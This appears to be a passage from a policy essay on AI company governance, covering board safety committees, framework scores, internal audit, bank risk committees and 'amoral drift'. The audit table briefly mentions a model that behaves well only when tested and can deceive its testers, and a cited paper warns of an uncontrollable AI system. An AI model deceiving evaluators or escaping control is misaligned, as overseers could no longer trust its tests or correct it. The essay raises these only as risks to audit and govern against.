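No rule would have stopped Anthropic from withdrawing its pledge to pause. SB 53 lets a developer weaken its framework if it publishes the change and the reasons within 30 days. The committee that Fan and Nguyen propose could have recommended against the withdrawal, but the full board would still have decided.

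The researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October had been in contact with outside evaluators, and SB 53 would also have given that contact little protection. The law covers reports to the attorney general, to federal authorities and to people inside the company with the authority to act. It does not mention nonprofits such as METR, which one of the researchers talked to as part of the job.

The most direct protection against unilateral drift would be a rule that executives may not release a major model until independent directors have seen the safety evidence and voted. The Accord, the European code and SB 53 all lack such a rule. A chief executive could tell directors about a product only after launching it, as happened with ChatGPT at OpenAI in 2022, without breaking any of their rules on board approval.

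## What comparisons and other industries show about such committees

An AI company can voluntarily require a board vote before releasing any major model. Naver, a South Korean internet company, comes close to this with a safety framework that leaves final decisions to its board or a risk management committee. Few other companies have done anything similar. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined twelve developers' frameworks and found a board-level risk committee in three, though one case was doubtful.

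### How twelve safety frameworks scored

The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, drew up 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on each one. A framework got 0 if it did not mention a practice, 50 if it described the practice reasonably well but left important gaps, and 100 if the description was exemplary. Vague wording such as "we may consider" lowered the score. The researchers published their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can challenge them.

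Anthropic scored highest overall, with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33, and the median was 18. The standard was deliberately high, but a framework combining the best provisions the researchers found would have scored 54 per cent overall and 75 per cent on governance, where the median was 20. Most developers could therefore greatly improve their governance by adopting one another's provisions.

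| Developer | Governance overall | Board-level risk committee | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 25% | 25% |
| G42 | 38% | 10% or less | 25% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 90% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 10% or less | 50% |
| Nvidia | 23% | 10% or less | 0% |
| Amazon | 21% | 10% or less | 0% |
| Naver | 18% | 90% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 10% or less | 10% |
| Meta | 15% | 10% or less | 0% |
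| Google DeepMind | 12% | 10% or less | 10% |
| Magic | 10% | 10% or less | 0% |
| Cohere | 7% | 10% or less | 0% |

Anthropic is the doubtful case. It had no designated risk committee, and got 25 per cent because its full board approved policy changes and received reports on models. (G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, did well on governance generally, but SaferAI had helped to write its framework, as the researchers disclosed.)

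OpenAI and Naver both scored 90 per cent for board oversight, but the score doesn't distinguish between a right to review decisions and the power to make them. Naver's directors make the final decision, whereas OpenAI's framework lets a release go ahead without the committee's vote, so the two companies' rules would affect a determined chief executive very differently.

The study also stresses that it grades documents, not conduct. xAI promised in its framework to share its test results, then released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the usual report on the model. xAI's draft framework had also set specific danger thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking, and the final version, published in August 2025, no longer contained them.

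A document can also make a company look worse than it is. Meta scored 10 per cent or less for board oversight, although a board committee has overseen its generative AI compliance since June 2025.

Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework contains firmer promises. AI Lab Watch, which uses broader evidence, including what companies do, ranked them the other way, giving Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5.

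Some of the scores are out of date. Anthropic's are based on its May 2025 policy, which it replaced in February 2026, and its board has since added a safety and risk committee. All six signatories of the White House Accord are among the twelve companies, and each promised a board committee. If they write those committees into their frameworks, several scores could rise from 10 per cent or less to about OpenAI's level before any of the new committees has delayed a model.

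### Internal audit and what it would test

OpenAI tied for the highest score for its board committee but scored zero for internal audit. On paper, its directors could ask for any report but had no team of their own to check whether it was true.

Schuett builds his case for such a team on the Three Lines Model, which most listed companies use to divide responsibility for risk. The first line is the people who make and sell the product and are responsible for managing its risks. The second line is specialists who advise and challenge them, such as a risk department. The third line is internal audit, which takes no part in the work of the other two and reports to the board, usually through the audit committee. At OpenAI, the research and product teams are the first line and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is roughly the second, but the company's framework describes no third line.

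An internal auditor examines whether the company has a sound way of deciding if a model is safe, but doesn't make that decision. Schuett identifies four things that could be wrong with tests of dangerous capabilities and suggests a check for each.

| Possible flaw | What an auditor could do |
|---|---|
| Nobody tests for a particular capability | Examine how the company chooses its tests, and find out through industry bodies what other developers test for |
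| Laboratory results say little about real use | Try to predict later results from an early set, to see how far the tests generalise |
| Testers play down results that would delay the model | Sit in on their discussions and challenge their interpretation |
| The model behaves well only because it is being tested | Run experiments to find out whether it can deceive its testers |

She could also hire outside hackers to attack the company's systems, and compare its practices with published standards for secure software. She would also check whether staff follow the safety framework. Such an audit may be most valuable for finding parts of the framework that the company has never put into practice, because directors would probably assume there were none.

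Schuett suggests that employees could also take their concerns to the internal auditor. The auditor works for the company, so an engineer could share confidential material with her without leaking it. With an internal auditor, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 would have had someone independent of management to talk to.

Schuett concedes that internal audit slows things down and that the people it inspects may resent it. OpenAI spent six months testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it, and Schuett thinks an auditor would plausibly have found flaws in the methods, which could have added weeks or months. He argues that such delays can also benefit the company. Alphabet, for example, lost $100 billion in market value after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration.

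Senior managers can also use informal influence to compromise the auditors' independence, so a company needs outside reviewers as well. The benefits depend on the auditors' expertise, but few people know both auditing and AI, and no established method exists for auditing frontier developers. Schuett proposes training auditors in AI and AI specialists in auditing.

Capture is the most serious of these problems, because an auditor who has been won over gives directors false confidence. The board can reduce this risk by keeping control of the head of audit's appointment, pay and dismissal. Adding more reviewers also has a drawback, since directors who receive many unconnected reports can suffer what auditors call "assurance fatigue". Schuett recommends that reviewers use the same terms and combine their reports where they can.

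When Schuett wrote, no frontier developer appeared to have an internal audit function. Stelling and colleagues later found a partial exception in Microsoft, whose framework is subject to "independent internal audit", though it isn't clear whether the auditors examine the safeguards or only the paperwork. G42 promises internal audits of compliance with its policy. Meta has internal auditors overseen by a board committee, but its safety framework gives them no role. The internal teams the Accord calls for will count as internal audit in Schuett's sense only if they are independent of the executives whose controls they check.

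### Bank risk committees and the crisis of 2008

Schuett cites research that links internal audit to stronger controls and less fraud in other companies. Banks are a harder test, because the 2008 financial crisis hit all of them while their risk committees and chief risk officers varied widely in strength.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, followed just over seventy large listed American bank holding companies between 1995 and 2010. They built an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk management was. Its components included whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was among its five best-paid executives, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, how experienced the risk committee's directors were, and how often they met. Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, less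 exposure to extreme losses and better returns during it.

Reporting lines seem to have mattered too. *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) found that banks did better in the crisis if their chief risk officer reported directly to the board rather than to the chief executive. Standard measures of good governance were mostly unrelated to performance or associated with worse performance.

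Other research is less encouraging. Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, found that setting up a board risk committee did not reduce a bank's risk on average. They argue that a committee can still be worth having because, for example, it might help directors make sure that the bank takes the risks they intend, which may be large.

These findings are compatible because Ellul and Yerramilli measured how much standing the risk managers and their committee had, whereas Stulz and colleagues looked at what happened when banks created a committee. It is easier for a bank to create a committee than to give its risk officer the standing to stop a profitable trade.

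Even the favourable results may be little evidence of what strong risk management does. A cautious bank is likely both to hire a powerful risk officer and to avoid bad mortgages, so it would come through a crisis well even if the officer never stopped anything. *This Time Is the Same* (Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz, 2012) provides some evidence that such differences between banks last. It found that banks that did badly in the 1998 financial crisis tended to do badly again a decade later. Researchers can allow for differences that stay constant, but a bank that becomes more cautious may strengthen its risk department and sell its riskiest assets in the same year, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

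The same problem would affect any comparison of AI companies. If Anthropic turns out to be more careful than its rivals, its founders' attitudes could explain both its unusual structure and the care. To isolate a committee's effect, one would have to study companies that didn't want one but were required by law to have it. The finding by Stulz and colleagues is therefore the more relevant one for compulsory committees, and it should lower expectations for proposals such as Fan and Nguyen's AI Safety Committee.

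The favourable results from banks are also weaker evidence about AI developers than they seem. When a bank makes reckless loans, its own shareholders lose money, so a risk officer who stops the loans protects them. If an AI model helps a stranger carry out an attack, most of the harm falls on people outside the company. A safety committee may therefore have to ask shareholders to give up profits to protect outsiders, and the banking studies did not test that.

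### Amoral drift

Some scholars doubt that any committee or structure can make a company keep its social commitments for long. In 2017, the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of listed companies to give up such commitments under market pressure. Amoral drift differs from unilateral drift because the directors may approve every step. Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment was authorised, but it could still be an example of amoral drift.

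Hart and Zingales's argument starts from shareholders who have consciences. Suppose a company that avoids pollution trades at $100 a share, and a bidder who plans to pollute offers $110. Someone who owns 100 of the company's billion shares gains $1,000 by selling, and her decision has almost no effect on whether the bid succeeds. She may sell even if she would rather the company stayed clean, and so may the other shareholders. Directors who expect this will let the company pollute, to raise the share price and keep the bidder away. Many directors also believe, wrongly in Hart and Zingales's view, that the law obliges them to maximise the share price.

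*AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (Tallarita, 2023) was the first paper to apply the idea to AI companies, soon after OpenAI's board took Altman back. Tallarita concluded that unusual corporate structures can help for a while but "cannot be a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks", according to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023). He warned that if an AI system became uncontrollable, it would be too late for a safety-minded board to shut it down.

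The original theory doesn't fit OpenAI well, because in 2023 nobody could make a hostile bid for the company and its directors had no duty to investors. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, offers a different mechanism. OpenAI and Anthropic protected their boards from shareholders but paid employees and suppliers partly in equity, which turned them into "superstakeholders". They have the same interest in profit as ordinary shareholders, who can only vote or sell, but they can also stop the company from working.

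Employees with equity have more reason to accept big risks than those on a plain salary, because they share in the gains if the risk succeeds. Salaried employees gain little and could lose their jobs if the company fails. OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion in about a year, so a $1 million stake would have grown to almost $2.8 million, ignoring dilution. After the board dismissed Altman, investors considered valuing the company's equity at zero. Microsoft had even more leverage than the staff because it supplied the servers, without which Altman had said OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed".

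This explains the events of November 2023 better than the original theory and is a serious objection to relying on independent directors. It also predicts that the pressure will be strongest at companies that depend most on scarce staff and computing power, as all frontier developers do.

The claim that companies drift whatever their structure is hard to test, because when a company keeps an expensive promise, defenders of the claim can always say it hasn't drifted yet. Good evidence against the claim would be a company that gave up a large profit to keep a commitment while its rivals went ahead, and held out for a year or more although staff and investors objected and no law required it. One such case could be luck, but several at companies with strong oversight, and none at comparable companies without it, would show that structure matters.

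OpenAI's training pauses and its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra meet only part of this test. They surely cost the company money, but they came after the attack on Hugging Face, when regulators and customers were watching and caution also made commercial sense. Its safety committee had requested two delays earlier, but outsiders don't know what those cost.

The best reply to the argument is the record of companies owned by charitable foundations. These companies are more common in Europe than in America, and include the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk, which a foundation controls. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* itself cites research by Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen that such companies are fairly profitable and may be better able to resist short-term pressure or stay committed to the foundation's mission. If so, drift isn't inevitable, because a company can succeed commercially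 and keep its social purpose.

The research also suggests that the structure works better when the foundation's directors keep some distance from the company's managers. OpenAI's Foundation does badly on this, since all but two of its directors also sit on the company's board. Anthropic's trustees are more separate, but according to the chapter, people with one-year terms are unlikely to come to think like owners the way the directors of successful foundations do. A drug maker's foundation also rarely has to choose between its mission and the company's main product, so these firms may never have faced a conflict as sharp as an AI developer's.

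Fried and Reiter, in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, worry about the opposite outcome. Ben & Jerry's had an independent board that fought its owner, Unilever, over the brand's social mission. They argue that OpenAI and Anthropic raise billions from investors who want profit, then let self-appointed guardians of the mission decide how much profit to sacrifice. They call the resulting tension "potentially unmanageable". If they are right, the guardians have real power and profit will not necessarily win. The record so far better supports those who expect drift, because OpenAI's directors lost the one open fight in which the company's survival was at stake.

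Companies could also try to change what the superstakeholders want. One option is to give staff more shares if the company meets its safety goals over three years and fewer if it doesn't. But someone has to judge whether the company met its goals, and a drifting board would judge generously. Executives almost always reach the social and environmental targets in their existing pay plans, according to research the chapter cites. Another problem is that some dangers would appear long after the three years were over.

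A company could also discourage drift by issuing bonds that it must repay only if it breaks its social commitments, and using the money to pay staff in cash instead of equity. If it raised $10 billion this way on a promise never to release a major model without its safety committee's approval, breaking the promise would cost it $10 billion. Employees who still held equity would then have a reason to defend the committee. Buyers would be hard to find, since they would get their money back only if the company broke its promise.
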